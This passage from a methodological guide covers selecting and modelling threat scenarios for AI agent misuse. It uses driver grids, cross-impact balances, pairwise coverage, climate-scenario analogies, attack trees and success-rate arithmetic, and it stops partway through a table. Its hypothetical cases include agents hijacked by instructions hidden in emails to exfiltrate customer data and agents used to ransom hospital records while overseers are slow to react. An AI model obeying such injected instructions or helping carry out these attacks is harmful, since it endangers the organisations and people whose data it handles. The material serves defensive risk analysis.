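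Like Rule C, Rules A and B are empirical. Rule A is a claim about how attackers behave. An attacker may not know that anyone reviews the agent's actions, or may disguise the attack as a series of harmless requests that the reviewer approves. The rule would also delete a case in which an overseer could have stopped a criminal before the agent acted but chose to gather evidence instead. Rule B assumes that the target's defences separate it from the agent, but an organisation might install a read-only agent inside an isolated network, where a disloyal employee could use it to find secret files. State hackers could also use a read-only agent to study a defended system from published documents, and then attack it by hand.

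The example grid may contain no formal contradictions, as expected when drivers don't overlap. If the analyst added a fifth driver for the agent's network connection, with "none" as a level, that level would contradict T3 (open network access) by definition. Some modellers see such contradictions as a sign of badly chosen factors. Ritchey disagrees when the factors come from people with different aims, as they did in the shelter study, because the contradiction then exposes a real conflict between their policies. A threat grid usually has one author and one purpose, so a contradiction there more likely means that two drivers overlap.

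Ritchey also recognises normative constraints, which exclude what people consider unacceptable or bad practice. His fire chiefs ruled out giving expensive equipment to untrained crews, although it was possible. Such constraints are useful when designing an organisation but dangerous when listing threats. A bank may forbid anyone to give an agent passwords when nobody outside the bank could stop it for a week (T4 with L4). If the analyst deletes the pair for that reason, the bank will have no scenario in which an employee breaks the rule.

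### Keeping the deletions reversible

Zwicky rated pairs only as possible or impossible because he worked by hand. Software made finer ratings practical in the mid-1990s, and Ritchey added a third, "K", for pairs that are possible but unlikely or far-fetched. All three rules should get a K, and X should be kept for formal contradictions. The analyst can then start without the affected combinations and restore them later.

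A K is useful only if someone can tell when to reverse it. The entry for Rule C might read, "Set aside T2 with H3 and H4 because isolated workspaces contain agents. Restore after any escape." Ritchey insists that the group write down its reasons during the session, because people soon forget or confuse them. He also expects analysts to defend the pairs they keep, with an example if necessary. A regulator who received such a table from an AI company could dispute a particular entry.

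The drawback of this caution is that the list stays long. Ritchey (2022), in *General Morphological Analysis*, reports that a consistency check can typically shrink a field by 90% or even 99%. Rules A and B remove 18% of the example grid, and adding Rule C raises that to 29%. A small reduction doesn't necessarily mean the work was poor. Ritchey notes that models of the distant future often keep most of their combinations because developments are hard to rule out with confidence. Developments in agents are also hard to rule out, because agents' abilities can change considerably within a year.

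Ritchey advises asking of each pair of drivers whether one constrains the other *directly*. An analyst who wants a shorter list may make the common mistake of adding a rule that treats an indirect connection as a direct one. For example, an analyst might reason that states attack well-defended targets and that read-only agents are no use against such targets, and so exclude read-only agents with state-directed users (T1 with I4). Rule B already covers the part of this argument about hardening. The new rule would also delete T1-L4-I4-H1, in which a state uses an unsupervised read-only agent to search the files on an exposed server, and the argument gives no reason to think that unlikely. In the example grid, the three rules link only intent with latency and tool access with hardening. The other four pairs of drivers have no constraints, and the analyst should not go looking for any.

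Ritchey also uses the check to test the levels. If two neighbouring levels get the same verdict against everything else, he considers them too close to distinguish and merges them. That test would merge T3 and T4, since none of the rules distinguishes between them. Merging them would be a mistake here, because two levels that are equally possible can still lead to different harms. An agent that starts with a hospital's passwords can do things that an agent with only an internet connection can't.

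### Cross-impact balance analysis

Verdicts of possible, unlikely or impossible can't capture tendencies, such as criminals tending to choose agents nobody is watching, or attacks pushing owners to improve their defences. Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle published cross-impact balance analysis, a method for handling such tendencies, in 2006. *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis Lab*, from ZIRIUS, the University of Stuttgart centre that developed the method, recommends it for subjects where people understand the connections only qualitatively and there are too many to think through unaided.

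*Socio-technical energy scenarios* (Weimer-Jehle, Vögele and colleagues, 2020) describes the procedure, in which experts score how each level of one driver affects each level of another, usually from −3 (strongly restricting) to +3 (strongly promoting). They score each pair of levels in both directions, because the effect of crime on defences differs from the effect of defences on crime. The example grid would need 192 scores, twice its number of pairs. Studies typically use 10 to 20 drivers with two to four levels each, and 15 drivers with three levels each would need 1,890 scores.

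To test a combination, the analyst takes each driver in turn and adds up the scores that the chosen levels of the *other* drivers give to each of its levels. The combination is consistent if every driver's chosen level has the highest total, or ties for it. Let zᵢ be the chosen level of driver i, and let Cᵢⱼ(a, b) be the score that level a of driver i gives to level b of driver j. The condition for every driver j and every alternative level b is then:

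Σᵢ≠ⱼ Cᵢⱼ(zᵢ, zⱼ) ≥ Σᵢ≠ⱼ Cᵢⱼ(zᵢ, b)

This example uses three drivers with two levels each. Intent is benign (I1) or criminal (I3), oversight takes under an hour (L2) or longer than a week (L4), and the target is an ordinary patched system (H2) or a segmented and monitored one (H3). The combination to test is I3-L4-H2, a criminal with an unsupervised agent and an ordinary target. The scores below are invented.

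| Chosen level | Effect on I1 | Effect on I3 | Effect on L2 | Effect on L4 | Effect on H2 | Effect on H3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I3 | – | – | −2 | +2 | −2 | +2 |
| L4 | −2 | +2 | – | – | −1 | +1 |
| H2 | −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 | – | – |
| **Total** | **−3** | **+3** | **−2** | **+2** | **−3** | **+3** |

The first row is based on the assumptions that criminals seek out unsupervised agents and that crime leads owners to strengthen their defences. The second is based on the assumptions that unsupervised agents attract criminals and that owners defend themselves better when they can't rely on anyone else to stop an agent. The third is based on the assumptions that ordinary defences attract criminals and have no effect on oversight.

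Criminal intent passes, with a total of +3 against −3 for benign intent, and so does slow oversight, with +2 against −2. But ordinary hardening has a total of −3 while the stronger defences have +3, so the combination fails. If we replace H2 with H3 and assume that good defences slightly discourage criminals (+1 for I1 and −1 for I3), the totals become −1 for benign intent and +1 for criminal intent, and the others stay the same. Every chosen level now has the highest total for its driver, so I3-L4-H3 is consistent.

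A combination is "consistent" here if its drivers keep one another stable, which is a stronger requirement than being possible. None of the three rules removes I3-L4-H2, and a defender should not ignore it, because criminals can strike before the owner has improved the defences. The regional hospital in T3-L3-I3-H2 might be in that position. For threat scenarios, it is better to treat a failed balance as a sign that a situation may not last than as a reason to delete it. The driver that is out of balance is the one likely to change, in this case the target's defences.

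### A test on the climate panel's scenarios

The best-known test of cross-impact balances used existing scenarios. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, published emissions scenarios that researchers went on to use widely. They were built around four principal storylines about how the world might develop. Schweizer and Kriegler (2012), in *Improving environmental change research with systematic techniques for qualitative scenarios*, scored the storylines for internal consistency and compared them with a very large number of other combinations of the same elements.

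They found that the IPCC's four storylines varied widely in consistency. The set also underrepresented futures with highly carbon-intensive development, which are at the dangerous end of the range.

In the *Link Foundation 2008-2010 Energy Fellowship Report*, Schweizer describes an earlier version of the analysis, from her 2010 dissertation. The IPCC had presented all the scenarios as equally plausible, but she found that the more consistent ones described self-reinforcing trends, while others described unstable periods of transition. Some highly carbon-intensive futures were perfectly consistent and stayed so when she changed the underlying judgements. Their emissions might exceed anything in the IPCC's set. One low-emission group, by contrast, became substantially more consistent when she assumed that global environmental policy had a stronger influence.

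Schweizer notes that real emissions had been tracking the highest rates the IPCC considered. This is encouraging, but it isn't a successful forecast, because the emissions studies she cites date from 2006 to 2008, before she finished the dissertation. A consistent scenario also isn't necessarily a probable one. Still, the result shows that a systematic search can find an important possibility that a prominent set of scenarios neglected, which is what an analyst would hope a threat grid could do. Weimer-Jehle and colleagues mention a few other comparisons that point the same way. They also report that a balance analysis can usefully narrow a set of scenarios, citing a study in which simply combining the factors would have led to misleading conclusions.

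Climate scenarios are only a partial guide to scenarios for AI agent misuse. A long-term climate scenario has to make sense over decades, so it is reasonable to look for trends that reinforce one another. An attack may need only one badly configured agent and one neglected server for an afternoon, so its drivers may not have to reinforce one another.

### Objections to the two methods

Both methods depend on the opinions of whoever fills in the table. Kemp-Benedict (2012), in *Telling better stories*, considered cross-impact balances a useful tool for the next round of climate scenarios, but warned that the experts' worldviews influence the results and that the formal procedure can hide this. In the worked example, whether I3-L4-H2 counts as consistent depends on one analyst's guess about hospital budgets. If crime and slow oversight had no effect on the target's defences, because hospitals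 couldn't afford to respond, then H2 and H3 would both total zero, and the tie would make the combination consistent.

Supporters reply that group discussion is just as subjective and leaves less documentation. Someone who disagrees with a score can change it and run the analysis again. Weimer-Jehle and colleagues recommend recording the reason for each score. They also warn that a consensus score may reflect only a majority vote or the influence of powerful members, so experts with conflicting views may need separate analyses. Schweizer also changes the judgements to see whether a result still holds. These measures make mistakes easier to find, but they don't make the original scores more accurate. Experts on AI agents also have a much shorter history to draw on than energy experts do.

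Another objection, noted in *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026), is that both methods return an end state instead of a sequence of events. The hospital combination had the same gap. This matters less for the example grid, because its levels mostly describe the conditions in which an attack begins, and the analyst can work out the events separately. It matters more for cross-impact balances, which favour settled situations over the changes that lead to them. An analyst can partly compensate by tracing what a failed combination turns into, as when H2 gave way to H3 above, or by scoring the drivers again for a later date.

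The last difficulty is that a third driver can change the relationship between two others. The ability to stop an agent within an hour (L2) probably discourages a criminal whose agent has to search for a way into a bank, but it may not discourage one whose agent already holds the passwords (T4) and can empty an account in five minutes. No single score for the effect of L2 on criminal intent is right in both cases. Weimer-Jehle and colleagues acknowledge that such relationships are hard to include and take experience to handle. One solution is to merge tool access and latency into a single driver with 16 levels, which makes the interaction explicit but requires many more scores. With four drivers, it is simpler for someone who knows the agent and the target to read the 210 combinations that remain after Rules A and B and mark the ones that make no sense.

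## Choosing a small working set of scenarios

One person could read through 210 combinations in an afternoon, but would need most of a working year to write them all out as full scenarios at a day each, and few people would read the result. The analyst therefore needs to choose a few combinations to write out in full, which form the working set.

Scenarios that the analyst leaves out tend to disappear from later work. For example, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes common thresholds for AI companies based on how much harm a model would add. For cyberattacks, it estimates this harm separately for each type of attack and adds up the results, so a type that nobody selected counts as zero harm.

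### Pruning by experts

The usual way to choose scenarios is to ask experts. Murray and colleagues, a team led by the non-profit SaferAI, did this for cyberattacks. They considered describing each attack by its actor, target, method, intent and the target's level of defence, but dropped the last two, arguing that the actor and method imply the intent and the target implies the level of defence.

A companion paper by Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, counts 560 possible combinations of five classes of actor, 16 sectors of critical infrastructure and seven types of attack. The actor classes come from the research organisation RAND and run from OC1 (amateur hackers) to OC5 (the top-priority operations of the most capable states). For the final selection, the team merged the sectors into four groups. It also replaced the attack types with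 fuller descriptions, because a type such as phishing is only one step of an attack.

The team then favoured attacks that had been common in the past, removed unrealistic ones, kept only those in which it expected AI to help the attacker noticeably, and dropped near-duplicates. Nine scenarios remained.

| | Actor | Target | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | OC1 | Financially attractive, rich in data | Deception and business email fraud |
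| 2 | OC2 | Financially attractive, rich in data | Data theft and extortion with purchased passwords |
| 3 | OC2 | Financially attractive, rich in data | Phishing and password-stealing software, to sell access to other criminals |
| 4 | OC3 | Financially attractive, rich in data | Flooding a service with traffic |
| 5 | OC3 | Small business | Ransomware and data theft through an internet-facing program |
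| 6 | OC3 | Large business | As in 5 |
| 7 | OC4 | Small infrastructure facility | Sabotage of control systems, reached through the office network |
| 8 | OC4 | Large infrastructure facility | As in 7 |
| 9 | OC5 | Government, defence or communications | Espionage with malware that changes its form |

Choosing common attacks suits this team's aim of estimating annual economic damage, but it also introduces the bias towards familiar cases that people complain about in brainstorming. None of the nine scenarios involves a worm, a program that spreads from machine to machine by itself. Worms are decades old, and GovAI's *Threat Modeling* reports include one from July 2026 on AI-enabled worms that damage data. The four target groups include transport and emergency services, but none of the scenarios involves an attack on them.

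The realism criterion has a different problem, which is that it relies on an empirical judgement about attackers' present skills, and AI may change those. The team removed attacks by hobbyists on critical infrastructure, for example, because hobbyists generally can't carry them out. Murray and colleagues recognise this problem, and they paired scenarios 5 and 6, and 7 and 8, to see whether AI lets the same attackers take on larger and better-defended targets. They say they avoided attacks that don't yet happen because, with no current attempts, there is nothing to compare an increase with. This is a good reason to leave a scenario out of a calculation, but a list of threats should still contain it, marked "K" for far-fetched if necessary.

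Omitting intent and defences is harder to justify. In scenario 4, an OC3 group floods a bank's website with traffic. It might want a payment, or it might want to punish the bank for a political decision, and paying would help only in the first case. Knowing the actor and the method therefore isn't enough to determine the intent. The paired scenarios use the target's size as a proxy for its defences. Large companies probably defend themselves better on average, but a large hospital can have a neglected server and a small one can have excellent security. An average is enough for estimating damage across thousands of businesses, but a hospital deciding whether to segment its network needs to see the same attack against a segmented and an unsegmented network.

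In the example grid, all nine scenarios have a malicious user, so none involves a hijacked agent or a reckless employee. Murray and colleagues also assume that attackers have complete access to the AI's dangerous abilities. They don't consider who might cut off the agent during the attack, so oversight latency plays no part in their selection.

Experts can reduce some of these gaps by choosing only part of each scenario. In *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (2026), law enforcement and policy experts helped pick three common but contrasting types of fraud. The researchers then combined each fraud with all three actor types, which also gave nine scenarios. Nobody had to judge which actor types were likely to commit which fraud, so no pairing could be left out for seeming unusual.

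### Including every pair of levels

The same idea works for all four drivers at once. The analyst chooses a set of combinations in which every level of each driver appears at least once with every level of every other driver, rather than picking the combinations that look important. The example grid has 96 pairs of levels from different drivers. Each combination contains six of these pairs, so the set needs at least 96 ÷ 6 = 16 combinations, and 16 are enough.

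| | L1 | L2 | L3 | L4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **T1** | I1-H1 | I2-H3 | I3-H4 | I4-H2 |
| **T2** | I2-H2 | I1-H4 | I4-H3 | I3-H1 |
| **T3** | I3-H3 | I4-H1 | I1-H2 | I2-H4 |
| **T4** | I4-H4 | I3-H2 | I2-H1 | I1-H3 |

For example, the cell in row T2 and column L4 stands for T2-L4-I3-H1, a criminal with an unsupervised agent in an isolated workspace and a target with an exposed weakness. Any pair of levels, such as I3 with H2, occurs exactly once in the table. Including every set of three levels takes 64 combinations, which can be found by keeping those whose four digits add up to a multiple of four.

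The method works well with extra drivers. With a fifth driver of up to four levels, such as how much of the attack the user delegates, 16 combinations would still be enough to include every pair.

However, three of the 16 combinations break the rules from the consistency check. T3-L1-I3-H3 and T4-L1-I4-H4 have attackers who accept outside approval of every action (Rule A), and T1-L3-I3-H4 has a read-only agent harming a specially defended system (Rule B). Deleting them would also lose 15 acceptable pairs that appear nowhere else in the table. The smallest set that respects both rules and contains the other 93 pairs has 18 combinations:

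| | L1 | L2 | L3 | L4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **T1** | I1-H1 | I2-H2 | I3-H2 | I4-H3 |
| **T2** | I1-H2 | I4-H4 | I3-H3 and I2-H1 | I2-H4 |
| **T3** | I2-H3 | I3-H4 and I4-H1 | I1-H4 | I1-H2 |
| **T4** | I2-H4 | I1-H3 | I4-H2 | I3-H1 |

The working set needs at least 18 combinations. Criminal and state-directed users each need four, one for every level of tool access, and Rule A excludes all eight from the L1 column. Benign and reckless users must each appear at L2, L3 and L4, which adds six. The L1 column needs four more.

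The idea comes from software testing. A device with 20 inputs of ten values each has 10²⁰ possible combinations, far too many to try. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) asked how many conditions must coincide before a program fails. Their example of a two-condition failure is a microwave oven that fails only when the power is on high and the timer is at 20 minutes. If no fault needs more than two conditions, tests that include every pair of input values will trigger every fault.

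Kuhn and colleagues examined 329 error reports from a large NASA data system. About two thirds of the failures needed only one condition to trigger them, and 93% needed no more than two. They also cite a review of recalled medical devices, in which testing all pairs of conditions would have exposed 97% of the faults, although only 109 of the 342 recall reports had enough detail to tell. None of the failures they reviewed needed more than six conditions. Kuhn's *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures* lists further studies with the same pattern, including a dissertation on network security.

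Other results are less favourable. Kuhn and colleagues report that for the planning software on a NASA spacecraft, testing all pairs found over 80% of some kinds of bug but only about half of the bugs in the engine and the interface. In *An Evaluation of Monte Carlo-Based Hyper-Heuristic for Interaction Testing* (2020), researchers inserted faults into train control software. Tests covering every pair found 52% of the faults on average, tests covering every triple 57%, and tests covering every set of four 60%. Artificial faults may be unlike natural ones, and the researchers don't consider their result conclusive, but it shows the pattern may not hold for all software.

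This evidence may not carry over to threat scenarios. Nobody has counted how many drivers must combine before an agent does serious harm. Kuhn and colleagues warn that the method may work less well when failures depend on the order of events, and an attack is a sequence of events. Even the favourable evidence doesn't support stopping at pairs. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* recommends including every set of four to six factors for very strong assurance. The example grid has only four drivers, so following that advice would mean writing out all 256 combinations.

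A more basic difference is that a faulty program fails when a tester runs it, whatever the tester expected, whereas a scenario only gives its readers a chance to notice something. The regional hospital, T3-L3-I3-H2, is in neither table, although all six of its pairs are in both. The table of 18 combines criminal intent with an ordinary target in T1-L3-I3-H2, but there the gang's agent can only read. To think of the hospital scenario, a reader would have to imagine the same gang with a more powerful agent. Such changes are usually small, since 192 of the 240 combinations missing from the table of 16 differ from a listed one in a single driver.

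The pairs method is therefore better for catching cases the team might forget than for proving that nothing is missing. It forces the team to consider cases such as T4-L2-I1-H3, an honest user's agent that holds passwords inside a well-monitored company. A selection based on past crimes would probably skip that case, even though a hijacker might target such an agent.

### Working back from outcomes

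Climate researchers have often chosen their scenarios from the other end, by deciding which outcomes they need and then finding drivers that lead there. Their best-known breakdown of drivers is the Kaya identity, named after the Japanese energy economist Yoichi Kaya:

CO₂ emissions = population × (GDP ÷ population) × (energy ÷ GDP) × (CO₂ ÷ energy)

The equation is always true because everything on the right cancels except CO₂. It is useful because people can study and forecast each factor separately. If population grows by 20%, income per person doubles, the energy needed per dollar halves, and the carbon released per unit of energy falls by a quarter, emissions change by a factor of 1.2 × 2 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.9, so they fall by 10%.

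No equation like the Kaya identity links the four drivers of agent misuse. Anterola and colleagues use a similar formula, multiplying the number of attacks by the chance of success and the harm per success. But a driver such as tool access could affect all three factors, by amounts that nobody has measured.

Very different combinations of the Kaya factors can produce the same emissions, so spreading scenarios evenly across the drivers doesn't guarantee a useful spread of results. The Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs) avoid this problem. O'Neill et al. (2014) defined them as plausible trends in society over a century, leaving out climate change and climate policy. The designers started from the results, asking how hard it would be for such a society to cut its emissions (mitigation) and to cope with a changed climate (adaptation).

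*The Roads Ahead* (2015) places five stories in this space. In SSP1, a world that turns towards sustainability, the challenges of cutting emissions and adapting to warming are both small, and in SSP3, a world of rival regions, both are large. SSP4 is a very unequal world that could cut emissions fairly easily but would leave many people exposed to warming. SSP5 is rich enough to adapt but depends on fossil fuels. SSP2 lies in the middle. The researchers chose these positions first, then worked out the trends in population, education, technology and so on that would lead to each.

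The newest scenarios for climate models start even more directly from outcomes. Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, define seven scenarios by their emissions, named High, High-to-Low, Medium, Medium-to-Low, Low, Very Low and Low-to-Negative. There are only seven because a full climate simulation takes a lot of computing. The economic storylines behind the emissions are only illustrative, since many others could lead to similar emissions. According to ScenarioMIP (2026), seven modelling teams took part, and the project chose one team's version of each scenario as the standard.

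Van Vuuren and colleagues asked for a High scenario "as high as plausible" and a Very Low one "as low as plausible", and they expect both to be less likely than those in between. They now consider the old high-emission scenario, SSP5-8.5, implausible because of cheaper renewable energy, new climate policies and recent emissions. *GCMagicc v1* (2026), which presents a fast approximation of climate models, reports 1.2 to 6.1°C of warming by the end of the century for the SSP scenarios and 1.2 to 4.2°C for the new set, including uncertainty about the climate's response.

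A team that deploys agents could ask two similar questions: how hard would it be to stop this attack, and how hard would it be to recover from it? Five combinations could then represent the corners and the middle:

| Combination | Event | Stopping it | Recovering |
|---|---|---|---|
| T4-L1-I1-H3 | An outside reviewer can refuse a hijacked agent's request to send spam from a company account | Easy | Easy |
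| T4-L1-I2-H1 | A careless administrator's agent asks an outside reviewer to let it delete the only copy of some records | Easy | Hard |
| T3-L3-I3-H2 | The gang's agent locks the hospital's records | Moderate | Moderate |
| T3-L4-I3-H2 | An agent on a criminal's own computer floods a shop's website | Hard | Easy |
| T4-L4-I4-H1 | A saboteur's agent with passwords wipes a neglected system and its backups | Hard | Hard |

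Five scenarios are few enough for senior managers to read, and the set is sure to include both a mild case and a severe one. Filling in the last column also shows that none of the four drivers covers backups, which recovery largely depends on. If two hospitals were both at T3-L3-I3-H2, one could restore its records overnight while the other lost them.

The drawback is that someone has to judge the outcome before anyone has worked out the attack in detail. The set also gives only one route to each outcome. That is acceptable for a climate model, where the emissions matter more than the reasons for them, but a defender has to block particular routes. An attack that is hard to stop because nobody is watching needs a different response from one that is hard to stop because the agent already has the passwords.

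### Finding the conditions for failure by simulation

When a computer model can calculate the outcomes, analysts can use it to choose scenarios. Benjamin Bryant and Robert Lempert developed this approach, called scenario discovery, in a 2010 article. The analyst runs the model many times with different values of the drivers, marks the runs in which a policy fails, and uses an algorithm to search for a simple description of the conditions those runs share. That description becomes the scenario. In *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support*, Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues (2015) contrast scenario discovery with traditional scenario planning, which uses qualitative methods to choose scenarios.

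Suppose a team simulates 1,000 attacks spread evenly over the example grid, and the defences fail in 200 of them. The algorithm finds that 150 of these failures lie among the 250 runs in which the agent has network access or passwords (T3 or T4) and nobody independent can stop it within an hour (L3 or L4). This region contains 75% of the failures, and the defences fail in 60% of its runs, compared with about 7% of the runs outside it. The scenario is then "a connected agent that nobody can stop quickly", whatever the user's intent and the target's defences.

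The analyst can narrow the region by adding the condition that the target is at H1 or H2. This might leave 125 runs, of which 110 (88%) now fail, but the region would capture only 55% of all failures. There is no correct balance between the two percentages. A team looking for one clear warning might prefer the narrow region, while a team that wants to miss as few failures as possible would keep the wide one.

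The usual algorithm starts with a region that contains every run. At each step it cuts a thin slice off one end of one driver's range, choosing the cut that leaves the highest share of cases of interest in the remaining region. The analyst later picks a stopping point. EMA Workbench's *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python* applies this to Bryant and Lempert's own data, which come from a model of biofuel policy with nine uncertain factors. Of 882 runs, 89 were cases of interest. The region defined by a limited supply of biomass, demand that responds little to price, and an expensive alternative fuel contained 76% of those cases, and 72% of the runs in it were cases of interest.

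The algorithm had also suggested a fourth condition, the cost of one type of biofuel, but the analysts dropped it because it wasn't statistically significant. Testing for significance matters because the method tends to overfit (*A generalized many objective optimization approach for scenario discovery*, 2018), which means it can pick up accidents of the particular runs. The search for a second region to explain the remaining 21 cases found nothing good enough. Failures that happen for unusual reasons may therefore get no scenario, and a brainstorming group is likely to miss them too.

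The main obstacle to using scenario discovery for AI agents is the lack of a trustworthy simulation. Researchers can run agents against a simulated corporate network and vary the tools, the defences and the time until someone cuts the agent off. Anterola and colleagues consider such tests the best public evidence of what agents can do in long attacks, but not a direct estimate of success against real organisations. The user's intent is also hard to simulate, and it affects which target they choose and when they give up. Scenario discovery would find the conditions under which the simulated network fails, which might differ from those under which a real hospital fails.

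### Attackers react and the climate doesn't

Methods borrowed from climate research have a further limit because attackers, unlike the atmosphere, choose their targets and respond to defences. NIST calls this response threat shifting. Murray and colleagues mention the ransomware group Cl0p, which used to lock its victims' data as well as steal it, but now increasingly just steals it. A defender who had invested only in backups to prepare for the older attack would have little protection against the newer one.

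This changes how to interpret a simulation. In the invented example, defences fail in 20% of runs, but that average applies only if attacks land on the grid at random. An attacker who knows about the dangerous region will aim for it, and defences there fail in 60% of runs. It also changes where to spend money. *Nature plays with dice* compares the best ways to protect several sites on a limited budget. Against chance events, the defender should concentrate on the sites where the money achieves most, but against an adversary it is better to spread the money to reduce the possible damage at the most vulnerable sites.

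Past frequency is a poor guide to what attackers will do once a new defence blocks their usual method, because they can switch to another. Suppose that 80 of 100 attacks exploit unpatched servers and 20 use stolen passwords, and half of each kind succeed. Patching every server would cut successful attacks from 50 to 10 if no attackers switched. If they all switched to stolen passwords and half still succeeded, there would still be 50. The actual number will usually be between 10 and 50, because switching costs money and requires skills that some attackers lack. Past frequency is a better guide to incidents caused by careless users, who aren't trying to get around defences.

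A working set can allow for this by including the attacker's next move. For each scenario with a malicious user or a hijacker, the analyst assumes the main defence works and asks which neighbouring combination the attacker would try instead. In the hospital case, the AI provider might learn to close criminal accounts within an hour, which lowers the latency from L3 to L2. The gang could respond by running an open-weight model on its own computer (T3-L4-I3-H2) or by buying a staff member's password first (T4-L2-I3-H2). The benefit of the faster response is the difference between the original attack and the gang's best remaining alternative, which may be small.

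The same principle can apply to simulations. The team can fix the drivers that the defender controls, let a simulated attacker choose the rest, and record the worst result instead of averaging over all the runs. This requires an assumption about what the attacker knows and what resources it has. Overestimating the attacker would make every defence look useless, so the simulation is worth running with both a well-informed attacker and a clumsy one.

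Selection by pairs has an advantage here because it doesn't depend on what attackers have done before. The 256 combinations also divide into 16 separate sets of 16, each of which contains every pair. A team could make its selection less predictable by using a different set every quarter, which would cover the whole grid in four years and mean that an attacker who obtained one set would learn little about the next.

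Adding one follow-up move to each of the 18 combinations that satisfy Rules A and B would enlarge the working set to as many as 36 scenarios. At a day each, they would take about seven weeks of work. A team with less time could write follow-up moves only for the scenarios it is using to justify spending on a new defence.

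## Turning a combination into attack steps and estimating success

The hospital scenario, T3-L3-I3-H2, still lacks the sequence of events that leads from the gang's first move to locked patient records. Security researchers have several methods for writing down such sequences and estimating how often they would succeed. *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (2013), a survey, sorts many of these methods into two families. One grew out of threat trees, which start from a feared event and work back to its causes. The other uses Bayesian networks, which link uncertain events by their probabilities.

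### Attack trees

An attack tree puts the attacker's goal at the top and divides it into smaller goals. *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) gives the example of opening a safe. A thief can pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open or arrange for a faulty installation. Any one of these is enough, so they form an OR branch. Learning the combination by eavesdropping forms an AND branch, because the thief has to both listen in and get the owner to say the numbers.

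The analyst can then assign a cost to each of the lowest steps and work upwards. An OR branch costs as much as its cheapest option, and an AND branch costs the sum of its parts. In Schneier's example, the cheapest attack that needs no special equipment is a $20,000 bribe. Paying the person who knows the combination a better salary might raise the price of a bribe to $80,000, but the thief could then switch to threats, the next cheapest option at $60,000.

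A simple tree for the hospital has five steps, and the gang needs all of them:

1. Get into the network, through an exposed server, with a staff member's password or by deceiving an employee (any one is enough).
2. Gain an administrator's rights.
3. Reach the records system.
4. Copy the records, so that the gang can threaten to publish them.
5. Lock the records and the backups.

Schneier points out that the attacker's characteristics determine which branches matter. Organised criminals may pay for an expensive attack and risk prison, while bored graduate students probably won't resort to blackmail. Tool access also affects which branches matter, since an agent at T4 may be able to skip the first step.

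Building a tree still requires brainstorming. Schneier advises trying to think of all the attacks on each goal, then giving the tree to someone else to extend, possibly over several months. But the tree narrows the questions, and a group can probably answer "how else could the gang get into the network?" more thoroughly than "what could go wrong?"

### The kill chain and ATT&CK

A kill chain lists the stages of an attack in order, from studying the target to achieving the attacker's aim. The best-known version is Lockheed Martin's Cyber Kill Chain. Defenders use it to look for stages where they could stop the attack.

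MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue is more detailed and doesn't impose an order. It had 14 tactics, or broad aims, when Guru and colleagues used it to classify banned accounts. In April 2026, MITRE split "defense evasion" into "stealth" and "defense impairment", bringing the version for corporate networks to 15 tactics (MITRE, *Updates*, 2026). The tactics contain 222 techniques, the specific methods that attackers use.

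Murray and colleagues considered building attack trees for their nine cyber scenarios but chose ATT&CK's tactics instead. They argued that no single network is typical of a whole class of targets, that there is little data on particular kinds of network, and that experts would have to estimate too many branches. They included a tactic in a scenario only if failing at it would ruin the attack. For ransomware against a small business, this left 11 of the 14 tactics. They dropped defence evasion because their estimates for the other steps already allowed for the attacker's efforts to hide. Including it would have counted the same obstacle twice and made the attack look harder than it is.

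The catalogue is useful as a checklist for scenario writers. A writer going through it may notice, for example, that the gang has no way to send commands to its software inside the hospital. The checklist is less helpful for scenarios with a hijacked agent, which may already have access to everything the attacker wants.

### Working back from the harm

*MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) adapts attack trees to AI agents. Its method, based on NIST's guide, starts with what the business could lose. The analyst maps the agent's tools, memory and data, marking where information crosses from an untrusted source to a trusted one. The owner then rates how bad it would be if someone read, altered or blocked each important asset. For the worst outcomes, the analyst builds a tree that runs from the harm to the attacker's objectives, then to general techniques, and finally to the specific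 routes in the system.

Their case study is OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that can run commands, browse the web, send messages and remember earlier sessions. They imagined a lone developer who runs a booking service and lets the agent answer customers' emails. A malicious customer wants other customers' personal data and has to achieve two objectives: take control of the agent with instructions hidden in an email, and get the data out. The developer is an honest user and the agent has access to the customer records, so this is a T4-I1 case.

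Van hamme and colleagues rate the likelihood of each route as low, moderate or high, based on the attacker's skill and the existing defences. They give each objective the highest rating among its routes, since the attacker will choose the easiest one. The overall likelihood is the lowest rating among the objectives, since the attacker must achieve all of them. They multiply this likelihood by impact, which gives a maximum risk score of 9.

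The booking service scored 9. Cutting the agent's programs off from the network didn't lower the score, because the agent could still send the data out in its messages. The score fell to 3 only when the developer both restricted whom the agent could email and removed suspicious links from its replies. The likelihood of a hijacking stayed high throughout, because the agent has to read customers' emails to do its job. Van hamme and colleagues conclude that limiting what a hijacked agent can do is more effective than trying to filter out every malicious instruction.

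This result also exposes a weakness of the example grid. The agent holds credentials before and after the restrictions, so it is at T4 in both cases, although the risk score falls by two thirds. An analyst who stopped at the combination would not see that the restrictions reduced the risk. MATRA is limited by the analyst's knowledge and by existing catalogues of attacks, and the paper demonstrates it on only one agent. According to the paper, though, the tree makes it easy to find the scenarios that a newly discovered technique affects.

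### Where each driver enters the calculation

A sequence of steps makes it possible to estimate how often an attack would succeed. In a simple version, each driver affects a different part of the sum:

successful attacks per year = attempts × chance that every step succeeds × chance of finishing in time

User intent mainly determines the number of attempts, and tool access determines which steps are possible or necessary. Target hardening determines the chance of success at each step, and oversight latency determines how long the attacker has. Suppose the gang attacks 50 hospitals a year, each of the five steps succeeds 80% of the time, and the gang has a 60% chance of finishing before the agent's provider closes the gang's account. The table shows the effect of changing one driver at a time, using invented numbers.

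| Case | Assumption | Calculation | Successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| T3-L3-I3-H2 | As above | 50 × 0.8⁵ × 0.6 | 9.8 |
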